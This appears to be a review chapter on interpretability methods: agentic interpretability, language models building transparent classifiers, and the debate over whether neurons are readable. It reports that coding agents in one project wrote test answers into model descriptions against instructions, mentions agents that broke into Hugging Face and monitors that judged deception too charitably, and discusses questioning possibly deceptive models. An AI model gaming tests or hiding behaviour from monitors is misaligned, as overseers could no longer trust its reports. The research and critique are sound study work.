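A more ambitious proposal is to have the target model teach people about itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, call this "agentic interpretability" and give it three components:

- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore, as well as answering questions.
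- **Multi-turn interaction.** Understanding builds up over a long conversation.
- **A mutual mental model.** The model keeps track, at least implicitly, of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user gradually forms a better picture of how the model behaves.

This approach differs from a chatbot that answers questions about itself because it uses a mental model of the user. If a user has mentioned that they know nothing about gravitational waves, a good teacher remembers this and adjusts later explanations. Without such a record, the model would have to guess what the user needs or explain everything at length.

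Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, which studies the network's internal parts, sometimes using a language model to describe activations in words. Inspection normally produces a fixed result that other researchers can examine, such as a map of important pixels or a diagram of a mechanism. A conversation leaves only a transcript, so they suggest having the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. They also value human understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will fall behind as models improve.

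One of their examples is chess. Earlier research had extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that can talk. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. This example and the others in the paper are hypothetical. The paper proposes research and contains no experiment showing that the method works.

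### Questioning a model while altering it

The most interesting of these hypothetical examples is "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while switching off some of its connections, amplifying activations or feeding particular inputs into a known mechanism. They would ask the model to explain what changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep a patient awake and talking during a brain operation to find out which areas matter.

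They think this could be useful even with a deceptive model, because the model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see inside it. Interrogators similarly compare a suspect's statements with physical evidence.

This has two problems. The same network produces both the behaviour and the explanation, so switching off part of it may damage the model's ability to explain as well as the behaviour. And a contradiction between the explanation and the internal evidence would not show that the model is deceptive. Kim and colleagues themselves write that models have little understanding of why they sometimes do well and sometimes badly, so an honest model would also contradict the evidence fairly often. The surgery might still expose false explanations, but only where researchers already have a reliable way to read the internal evidence, which inspective methods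 are meant to provide.

### What its proponents concede

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation covers only what the participants think to raise, so it is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviour. The model's picture of its user could also change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. Conversation relies on the model to cooperate, too. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe and overt deception, and wanted researchers to use this period to catch up. For high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they recommend inspective methods instead of conversation.

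Evaluation is the hardest part. Researchers can show everyone the same explanation in an ordinary user study, but in a conversation each person's replies shape the explanation, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also objects that the result depends on the course of a particular conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce or to compare with another method's.

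Kim and colleagues propose testing only what the person can do after the conversation. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the model's output, and $c = f(x, y)$ a property the person is trying to learn about, such as whether the model would rate $y$ as a good answer. After the conversation, the person predicts this property for new cases, giving $\hat{c}$. The score is how often $\hat{c}$ equals $c$. If nobody can compute $f$, researchers can instead measure success at a larger task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

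This is a good test because a convincing but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. It would need a control group that sees the same examples without the explanations, since people might learn the pattern from examples alone. It is also expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for the human learners during development. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later project that shares three authors with the position paper, goes further and makes a language model the intended reader. It automatically develops prediction tools and scores them partly on whether a language model can answer questions about a fitted tool's behaviour from its printed description. People benefit only if the language model then accurately passes on what it has read.

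Finally, Kim and colleagues argue that even if a model can't say why it behaves as it does, it and the researchers can find out together, as when someone talks through their habits with a friend who asks, "What would you do in this case?" The model's answers to such questions are useful because researchers can check them by running the case. Researchers also need to test the model's theories about itself before relying on them.

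## The case for using a large model to build a small transparent one

Rudin's remedy of replacing the black box with a transparent model works well on tabular data but badly on text, where transparent models have long performed worse than large networks. Some researchers try to close this gap by using the large model only at the design stage. It supplies knowledge of language while people build a small transparent model, which then makes the decisions. If this works, the large model makes no decisions that need explaining.

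### A table of weights for phrases

Suppose a program has to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The usual transparent method gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, but it fails on "not bad", because "not" and "bad" both look negative alone. Giving every short phrase its own weight would help, but there are too many phrases: a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases. In one collection of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once, too rarely to learn a reliable weight.

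Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, proposed a method called Aug-Linear that gets around this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The method has four steps:

1. Split the text into words and short phrases.
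2. Run each phrase through the language model separately to get its embedding, $\phi(x_i)$.
3. Add up the embeddings of all the phrases in the text.
4. Fit a linear model that weighs the numbers in the sum.

The resulting score is

$$\text{score} = \beta + w \cdot \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

where $\beta$ is a baseline and $w$ is a list of weights as long as one embedding. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training only has to find $\beta$ and $w$, however many phrases there are.

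The right-hand side makes the model transparent. Each phrase contributes $w \cdot \phi(x_i)$ regardless of the rest of the text, so a program can compute all the contributions in advance and store them in a table. Scoring a review then no longer requires the language model. Step 2 handles each phrase separately because, if the language model read the whole review at once, its attention steps would combine information from different words and no phrase would have a fixed contribution.

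Take the review "Not bad but too long". The numbers are invented, and the embeddings have two entries, while real ones have hundreds. Let $w = (2, -1)$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Phrase | Embedding $\phi$ | Contribution $w \cdot \phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| not | (0.0, 0.3) | −0.3 |
| bad | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1.0 |
| but | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.0 |
| too | (−0.1, 0.0) | −0.2 |
| long | (0.0, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| not bad | (0.9, 0.2) | +1.6 |
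| bad but | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.3 |
| but too | (0.0, 0.1) | −0.1 |
| too long | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to −1.2, and the baseline brings the score to −1.0. The logistic formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ turns this into a 27% probability that the review is positive.

Anyone with the table can redo this sum, as long as they include all the overlapping rows. The row for "not bad" adds 1.6, but every text that contains "not bad" also contains "not" and "bad", so the three rows together add only 0.3.

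### What it costs in accuracy

Singh and colleagues tested Aug-Linear on four datasets of film reviews, financial news and emotions in tweets. It averaged 87.7% accuracy, against 83.4% for the best of the ordinary transparent methods. Its embeddings came from BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, which they first trained further on each dataset. BERT, which is opaque, averaged 92.9% when it classified the texts itself.

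In their abstract, Singh and colleagues instead stress that Aug-Linear can beat GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. That comparison is rather weak, because GPT-J had no training on these tasks and scored 27% on the financial news, where random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Language models have also improved much since then. BERT is the better benchmark because it shows what a user gives up by choosing the table.

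The table is roughly a thousand times smaller than BERT, and scoring a text takes only a few look-ups and one sum. It is still far too long to read, since the datasets contain between 40,000 and 200,000 different three-word phrases. People can follow any single decision completely, but to audit the whole model they have to search the table or sort it by weight.

Such an audit would at least find mostly sensible weights. Singh and colleagues compared the weights with people's ratings of how positive each phrase sounds. The rank correlation was 0.63, against 0.39 for an ordinary model that learns a separate weight for each phrase. A model trained only on single words and pairs could assign weights to three-word phrases, such as "not very amusing", and these correlated even better with the ratings (0.71). Computing a weight for a new phrase requires running BERT again, but the weight can then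 be added to the table and inspected like the others.

As a compromise, Aug-Linear can handle the texts it is confident about and leave the rest to BERT. When each model handled half of the texts in a test, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. This would be awkward for a bank, because the opaque decisions would be made on the difficult cases, which are probably the ones people dispute most.

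### Trees and rules

The same paper describes Aug-Tree, which improves a decision tree. An ordinary algorithm picks the phrase, such as "not good", that best divides the training texts. GPT-3 then generates 100 similar phrases, and the algorithm discards any that make the division worse. The branch then checks whether the text contains "bad", "poor", "dull" or another of the remaining phrases. Three PhD students rated how well the added phrases matched the original ones, and the average ratings were above 4 out of 5 on every dataset, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. However, the trees were less accurate than Aug-Linear.

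Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, go further and have a language model write the whole classifier. Their system, CLIPPER, shows the model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule as a short Python function. An ordinary program tests the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the examples that the accepted rules get wrong, and asks for another rule. Each accepted rule gets the weight

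$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the total weights of the positive and negative examples the rule covers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A rule covering positives with a total weight of 0.30 and negatives with 0.05 gets about 0.9. To classify a new case, the program adds a baseline to the weights of the rules that apply and checks whether the total is positive. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data, so a person can read all of it.

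CLIPPER's large gains were on text. With 750 training examples, it misclassified 16.4% of texts, compared with 26.0% for the older rule-learning algorithm it builds on. On tables, including the COMPAS data, the two performed similarly. CLIPPER generally did better with little data, but with 2,000 examples the older algorithm had the lowest error of any method. The results on tables fit Rudin's evidence that people can already build good transparent models from such data without a language model.

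CLIPPER doesn't need an especially large model. Kumar and colleagues tried six language models, one with only nine billion parameters, and the error rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Their default model cost about four cents per classifier. Asking for one rule at a time mattered more than the choice of model. When the default model had to write the complete classifier at once from up to 100 examples, its error rate with 1,200 training examples was 24.8% instead of 22.4%.

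### Classifiers built on named concepts

Some judgements, such as whether a loan applicant's income is irregular, may depend on a whole paragraph, which makes them hard to capture with phrases and patterns. A concept bottleneck model handles this by first answering a few named questions about the input and then combining the answers with a simple formula. For the baker whose income "varies by season", one question might be "Does the applicant describe an irregular income?", with a fixed number of points for "yes". Researchers used to choose the questions and label the training data by hand, but language models can now do both.

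*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a system of this kind called HACHI, which makes predictions from clinical notes. A language model extracts key phrases from the notes, proposes yes/no questions, and answers each question for each note. The system then searches for the small set of questions that best predicts the outcome, within limits that a clinical team sets. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) presents a related method that repeatedly drops one concept, has a language model propose possible replacements and label the data with them, and uses a statistical test to decide whether to accept one.

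These classifiers depend on the language model more than a phrase table does. Someone has to answer the questions for every new note, and unless a clinician does, the language model takes part in each decision. People can check its answers against the note much more easily than they could check a free-form explanation, but they can't work out how the model arrived at an answer that seems wrong.

The choice of questions is also unstable. Earlier concept-based methods were highly sensitive to this choice, and separate runs of HACHI can produce different models from the same data. HACHI's designers treat the differences as useful information about which concepts matter. That helps the clinical team, but a patient's prediction, and the reason for it, may still depend on which run the hospital adopted.

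### Where the weights and concepts come from

A drawback of all these methods is that people can follow the final model without knowing why it has its particular weights or concepts. CORELS builds its rule lists from the training data alone, whereas an Aug-Linear weight also depends on an embedding that BERT computed with parameters nobody can interpret.

Suppose a bank built a phrase table from applicants' notes, and "single mother" had a negative weight. Anyone reading the table could see the weight and delete the row, but they could not easily tell whether it reflected the bank's repayment records or associations that BERT had picked up from its training text. Deleting the row might not be enough, because "raising two children alone" would probably have a similar embedding and therefore a similar weight. The bank could search the table for such phrases, so it would still be better off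 than with an opaque model.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much a language model's background knowledge matters by replacing all the column and category names in their tables with meaningless codes. Average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, so the model had been using both the examples and what it already knew about things like income and criminal records. This knowledge is the main benefit of the approach, but some of it may be false or prejudiced. Testing each rule on the training data catches false assumptions that hurt accuracy, but not prejudices that are also present in the data.

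A missing concept is harder to find than a bad weight, because nothing in the finished classifier shows that the language model failed to propose a relevant concept. The Bayesian paper notes that a language model can usually review only a few cases at a time, so its proposals are far from optimal.

### Explaining a dataset

The small model can be useful as a description of the data when nobody wants to automate a decision. Singh and colleagues point out in their position paper that scientists often want a trustworthy interpretation and have no plans to deploy a language model.

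In a neuroscience example from the 2023 paper, one person listened to hours of stories in a brain scanner, and Aug-Linear predicted the activity at each of 95,556 points in the brain from the words just heard. Its predictions were more accurate on average than BERT's, so transparency did not reduce accuracy here. At the point it predicted best, the phrases with the largest weights included "are you sure" and "wow I never", which suggests that the region responds to questioning or disbelief. Singh and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by playing new phrases to people in a scanner. A false hypothesis would fail that test regardless of how BERT produced its embeddings, so the opaque origin of the weights matters much less here than in a loan decision.

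### Letting agents design the models

In the methods so far, people designed the type of transparent model and the language model helped fill it in. *Agentic-imodels*, by Singh and colleagues (May 2026), uses coding agents to invent new types. These agents are language models that can edit files and run programs repeatedly without supervision. The agents, Claude Code and Codex, rewrote a program that predicts a number from a table. The system scored each version for accuracy and readability, and the agent used the scores to decide what to try next. Nine main runs produced 467 working predictors.

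To score accuracy, the researchers ranked all the predictors by their error on each of 65 datasets, averaged the ranks and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, where lower is better. To score readability, they had GPT-4o answer questions about each predictor using only its printed description.

In one test, the data follow $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, and a third feature, $x_2$, has no effect. A standard linear method prints

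$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

and the question is what it predicts when $x_0 = 2$ and the other features are zero. The right answer is 5.97, and a program marks GPT-4o's reply as right or wrong, allowing a small margin. Other tests ask which feature matters most, or what input would produce a given prediction. The agents worked with 43 such tests, and the researchers kept back another 157 for the final evaluation.

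The table compares TabPFN, an existing neural network for tables, with four of the predictors that the agents designed.

| Predictor | What makes the predictions | Error rank (lower is better) | Held-out reading tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Pretrained neural network | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM | Equation with bends in it, plus a second model that corrects it | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Boosted trees, with a separate equation for the description | 0.36 | 80% |
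| HingeGAM | Equation with bends in it | 0.49 | 78% |
| TinyDTDepth2 | Decision tree with four end points | 0.59 | 71% |

Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the tests, but the most readable existing methods had error ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. Singh and colleagues conclude that their agents found much better combinations of accuracy and readability. The pattern held when they tried 103 of the new predictors on 16 datasets the agents had never used.

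Some agents cheated by writing answers to the reading tests into the descriptions in several predictors, even though the instructions prohibited it. The researchers caught them because those predictors' scores fell on the 157 new tests.

The project also tested whether the new predictors help agents analyse data. The BLADE benchmark has 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o scored four agents' analyses from 1 to 10 against the experts' work. With access to the new predictors, the weakest agent's average rose from 4.36 to 7.52 and the strongest agent's from 8.09 to 8.73. Recommending existing packages in the same words made little difference, so the gain probably did not come from the wording of the prompt. However, GPT-4o had also been the reader during the search, so it may give higher scores to analyses based on descriptions that suit it.

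### The equation and the hidden model

HingeEBM predicts almost as well as TabPFN, but the one-line equation that helps make it look like the best result in the table does not fully describe how it predicts. HingeEBM first fits an equation whose slope for each feature can change at certain values. If enough error remains, it fits a second, more complex model to correct that error. The printed description leaves out the second model and gives each feature a single slope.

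Singh and colleagues show this with a simple dataset. The feature $x_2$ has a slope of 1.5 when it is positive and 0.3 when it is negative, but HingeEBM prints a single slope of 1.54. When $x_2$ is −2, the printed equation gives it an effect of about −3.1, while its real effect in the data is −0.6. The hidden model captures the change in slope, so its predictions can be accurate even though the description is badly wrong. The description is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

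This is the kind of post hoc explanation that Rudin criticizes, printed by a predictor that looks transparent. At least four of the ten predictors that the project highlights have a similar hidden component, and their error ranks are between 0.19 and 0.36. The five whose summaries mention no hidden or "teacher" model have ranks between 0.48 and 0.62, a much smaller improvement on existing readable methods. TinyDTDepth2 really is transparent, but people have built four-way decision trees for decades.

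The reading tests can miss this problem because they use simple artificial data, on which the hidden part often has little left to correct. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, a stricter reader, revealed some of the problem. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer because the description lacked the necessary information, and HingeEBM passed 50% of the tests. In a separate run that used GPT-5.4 throughout, the most readable new predictors passed about 73%, only slightly more than the 69% for ordinary linear regression.

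A better score would also compare the description's predictions with the predictor's on real data. Any large disagreement would count against the predictor, so the agents would have less reason to hide a second model.

### Whether a language model counts as a reader

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their readability score reflects what people can understand, and they leave that question to future user studies. Testing with a language model is much cheaper than recruiting people, and others defend it as an approximation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which automated readers' scores correlated with people's judgements of how useful explanations were.

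Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, with and without explanations of the classifier. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model with no explanation and no examples scored above 70%. It evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and adding explanations usually changed its score very little. In one comparison, a relevant description of the category "dentist" ("D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth") led to the same average score as one built on general academic words such as "Professor".

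That shortcut is less of a threat to the reading tests in *Agentic-imodels*, because their features have names like $x_0$ and GPT-4o can't guess the answers from general knowledge. But a language model can also do things that people find hard, such as adding up fifteen signed terms or keeping track of a long table, so GPT-4o could pass the tests using a description that a loan officer couldn't follow.

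Interpretability concerns what people can learn about a model, so it isn't enough for a language model to be able to read the small model. People must also be able to check the language model's claims against the small model. This is straightforward with a four-way tree, but not with a description that only a language model can use.

### Beyond tables and short texts

This approach has succeeded on tasks where each answer is a single label or value. Aug-Linear and Aug-Tree classify sentences and short reviews, or predict a number from a few words. The predictors in *Agentic-imodels* only output numbers, and its tables had at most 50 columns and 1,000 rows. The most ambitious case is probably a version of CLIPPER that copies single values, such as a laboratory result, out of long patient notes. Its rules did nearly as well as rules that researchers had written with the help of a much stronger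 model.

Nobody has shown that a small transparent model can hold an open-ended conversation or work as an agent. In those tasks the output can be almost any text or action, so the model can't add up the contributions of phrases and rules to choose from a fixed list of answers. Singh and colleagues concede that even in classification, their transparent models cannot capture some interactions between words that a language model can.

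A small model can still help people examine a large one. Kumar and colleagues point to the work of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text-matching rules that sorted the OpenAI agents' messages. They used rules instead of having a language model sort the messages directly because METR had found that language models tended to describe the agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably. A text-matching rule can also miss deception, but anyone can read the rule and see which messages it would miss.

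## Whether complexity and interpretability are really opposed

Small transparent models cannot yet replace chatbots or agents, so people who want to understand those systems have to study the large networks themselves. Most people expect this to get harder as networks grow, but some researchers disagree and argue that people can understand even a very large network. Their claim goes further than Rudin's, which is that transparent models need not be less accurate on tabular data.

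### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spent much of his career studying the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger reported one of his conjectures in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah expected the concepts inside models to become harder to understand as the models get stronger, then easier, then harder again:

1. The simplest models, such as a linear model with a few inputs, are easy to understand.
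2. Somewhat stronger models have "confused abstractions". They lack the capacity to represent the right concepts cleanly, so they rely on muddled approximations.
3. Stronger models have "crisp abstractions", which people recognize because they use similar concepts themselves.
4. Models that go well beyond human ability develop concepts that are increasingly alien to people.

For example, a weak image classifier might identify cars by a mixture of grey patches and horizontal lines that nobody has a word for. A better one might detect wheels and windows, and a superhuman one might use a pattern that no person has noticed.

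If Olah was right, then over the middle part of the curve, more capable models are easier to read. But the curve was a guess, and it describes how recognizable each concept is. That is a poor guide to the total effort of reading a network, because a network could have only crisp concepts and still have too many for anyone to read.

### Sullivan's argument about evidence

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that "link uncertainty", rather than complexity, stops scientists from learning about the world through a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about.

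Two of her examples are image classifiers. One detects skin cancer from photographs of moles. Medical research already connects a mole's appearance with melanoma, so the classifier's success can add to what doctors understand about dangerous moles. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but it could have relied on grooming or on how people choose to photograph themselves. Making the network smaller would not provide the evidence that the theory lacks.

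Sullivan's argument is persuasive for scientists who want to know about moles, but less so for a loan applicant who wants to know about the model that refused the loan. It is also hard to learn about moles from a model without knowing something about the model. If the skin cancer classifier relied on the rulers that doctors sometimes photograph next to suspicious moles, the research on moles would not support its predictions. Somebody would therefore have to find out what the network responds to before trusting the link between its predictions and that research. The argument makes complexity less important for science, but people still need some way to look inside complex networks.

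### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Researchers who tried to look inside neural networks usually began with individual neurons. They collected the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what those inputs had in common. This often failed. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023 responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like these, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

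The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts share neurons, so a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. In the version below, each concept is a pair of activations, and the five pairs are evenly spaced around a circle.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
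|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| snow | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair, entry by entry, and adds the results. If only "dog" is present, the activations are (1, 0). "Dog" then scores 1, "apple" and "snow" score 0.31, and the other two score below zero, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only "dog". If "dog" and "heart" are both present, the activations add up to (0.19, 0.59). Both then score 0.19, while "apple", which is absent, scores 0.62. Such errors do little harm if the two concepts rarely occur together.

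Someone who studied neuron A alone would find that it responds strongly to dogs and weakly to apples and snow. Looking for a common theme would be pointless, because under superposition the three share a neuron only to save space, and many other arrangements would have worked just as well.

Researchers therefore tried to recover the concepts with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a combination of directions from a large dictionary:

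$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the $j$-th direction in the dictionary, $f_j$ is how much of it this input needs (zero or more), and $b$ is a fixed baseline. Training chooses the dictionary, and the rule for computing each $f_j$, to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rewritten activations. The second penalizes using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the toy example, a successful autoencoder would find the five directions in the table and rewrite (1, 0) as one unit of "dog".

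The method found many directions that people could name, but the rewritten activations were a poor substitute for the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

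The directions also turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a direction that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks like detecting lies, the directions generally did no better than simpler methods.

All this suggested that complexity hinders interpretability. A network with more concepts than neurons would represent several concepts with the same neurons, and the main tool for separating them lost much of what the network had learned. Olah once said, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

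### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Goodfire published the essay on 15 October 2026 and revised it on 30 October. He had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and helped make the case for superposition, so he is partly arguing against his own earlier position.

He went back to the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron, looked for a shared feature, and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. This alone would prove little, since people can find something in common between almost any two pictures, but the new description can also be tested on other pictures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that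 it responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

The other famous evidence was a circuit, a group of connected neurons that do a job together. In 2020, Olah and Cammarata described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in spare space so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure their explanation requires.

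His own explanation for most polysemantic neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last steps would think the combination was arbitrary.

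If superposition is right, a network with fewer neurons has to represent more unrelated things with each one, whereas if recursive generalization is right, its neurons cover broader categories. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300, and reports that he could interpret all of them. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

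Cammarata also found that the network's design mattered a great deal. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Researchers have since changed how they design such networks to help deep layers learn. In a network with these changes but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is probably the essay's best evidence that complexity was not the problem, since the network's size stayed the same. However, Cammarata is reporting his own reading of the neurons, and an image classifier has a much narrower task than a language model.

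He claims that bigger language models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize because the passages that activate them have more in common. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes some of his examples. One neuron tracks the feeling of being proved right when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Another responds mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali, which looked like an arbitrary mixture at first. The decoded addresses turned out to contain words with "pr", and so did the translated Bengali. The neuron did have one theme, but nobody would have found it just by looking at the text.

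### What the percentages measure

The essay's percentages attracted the most attention. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, to be interpretable. Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model that year scored how well a person understood each neuron, with a median of 0 out of 14. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks, based on a random sample of 500, that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

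The sample of 500 is large enough. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

so the true share is probably between 66% and 74%. Bad luck in the sampling cannot account for the difference from 1.7%. But this calculation takes for granted that people agree on which neurons have one main meaning, and they do not.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In GPT-2 XL, activations never go far below zero, so the positive pole does nearly all the work. Many newer models, including Qwen3-32B, compute each activation as a product:

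$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $g$ and $u$ are lists of parameters belonging to the neuron, and SiLU is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and roughly preserves large positive ones. The first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs have opposite effects on later layers.

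Counting the two poles separately is therefore reasonable, but it raises the score. A neuron that is positive for legal contracts and negative for recipes has two functions, while each of its poles has one. If 90% of poles had a single function, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have a single function in only 81% of neurons.

The 2023 figure also measured something different from the new ones. It counted neurons whose activations could be predicted well enough from an automatically written description, so a bad description could make a simple neuron fail. The new figures count neurons or poles that seem to have one main meaning. thezvi therefore warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Even the 70% and 90% figures are hard to compare, since they count different units in models with different designs.

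The results also depend on which activations people count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump that responds weakly to people connected with him. Counting weak activations tends to add related jobs. In a few small samples of only strong activations, he found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against taking any single score too precisely, and says he kept a rough number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

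Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's test for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a harsher view from Chris Potts of Stanford, who thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

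This dispute is partly about what counts as one job. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are one job if a job includes everything a neuron took on through a series of related steps, and two otherwise. Calling them one job doesn't make the neuron any easier to predict, because a series of sensible steps can link two very different uses. The steps explain why the two share a neuron, but people still have to know about both.

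Even a 90% success rate leaves a lot unexplained in a large network. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of them are not understood, that is 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

### Judging neurons by their effects

Two later papers avoid some of the argument about words by studying what neurons do inside the network as well as which texts activate them.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), co-authored by Cammarata, is the technical companion to the essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate feed-forward blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each neuron, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped the activations that played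 the same role. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on a neuron's strongest activations, since people can describe them most precisely and the model depends on them most.

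A 2.9% rise might be worse than it sounds, though. Bushnaq argued that, in general, an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing an already low loss takes far more computing power. An average over ordinary text can also hide large errors on a few difficult tokens, such as those in the crucial step of a proof.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides support from another company, Anthropic. The paper looks at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about who wrote a Gospel. The questions have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts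 that activate this neuron does not mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So knowledge can be spread across a network and still be readable.

The "John" neuron also shows how much a single meaning can leave out. Someone who knows that it adds "John" understands its effect on the answer, but cannot tell whether the conversation was about hacking or religion.

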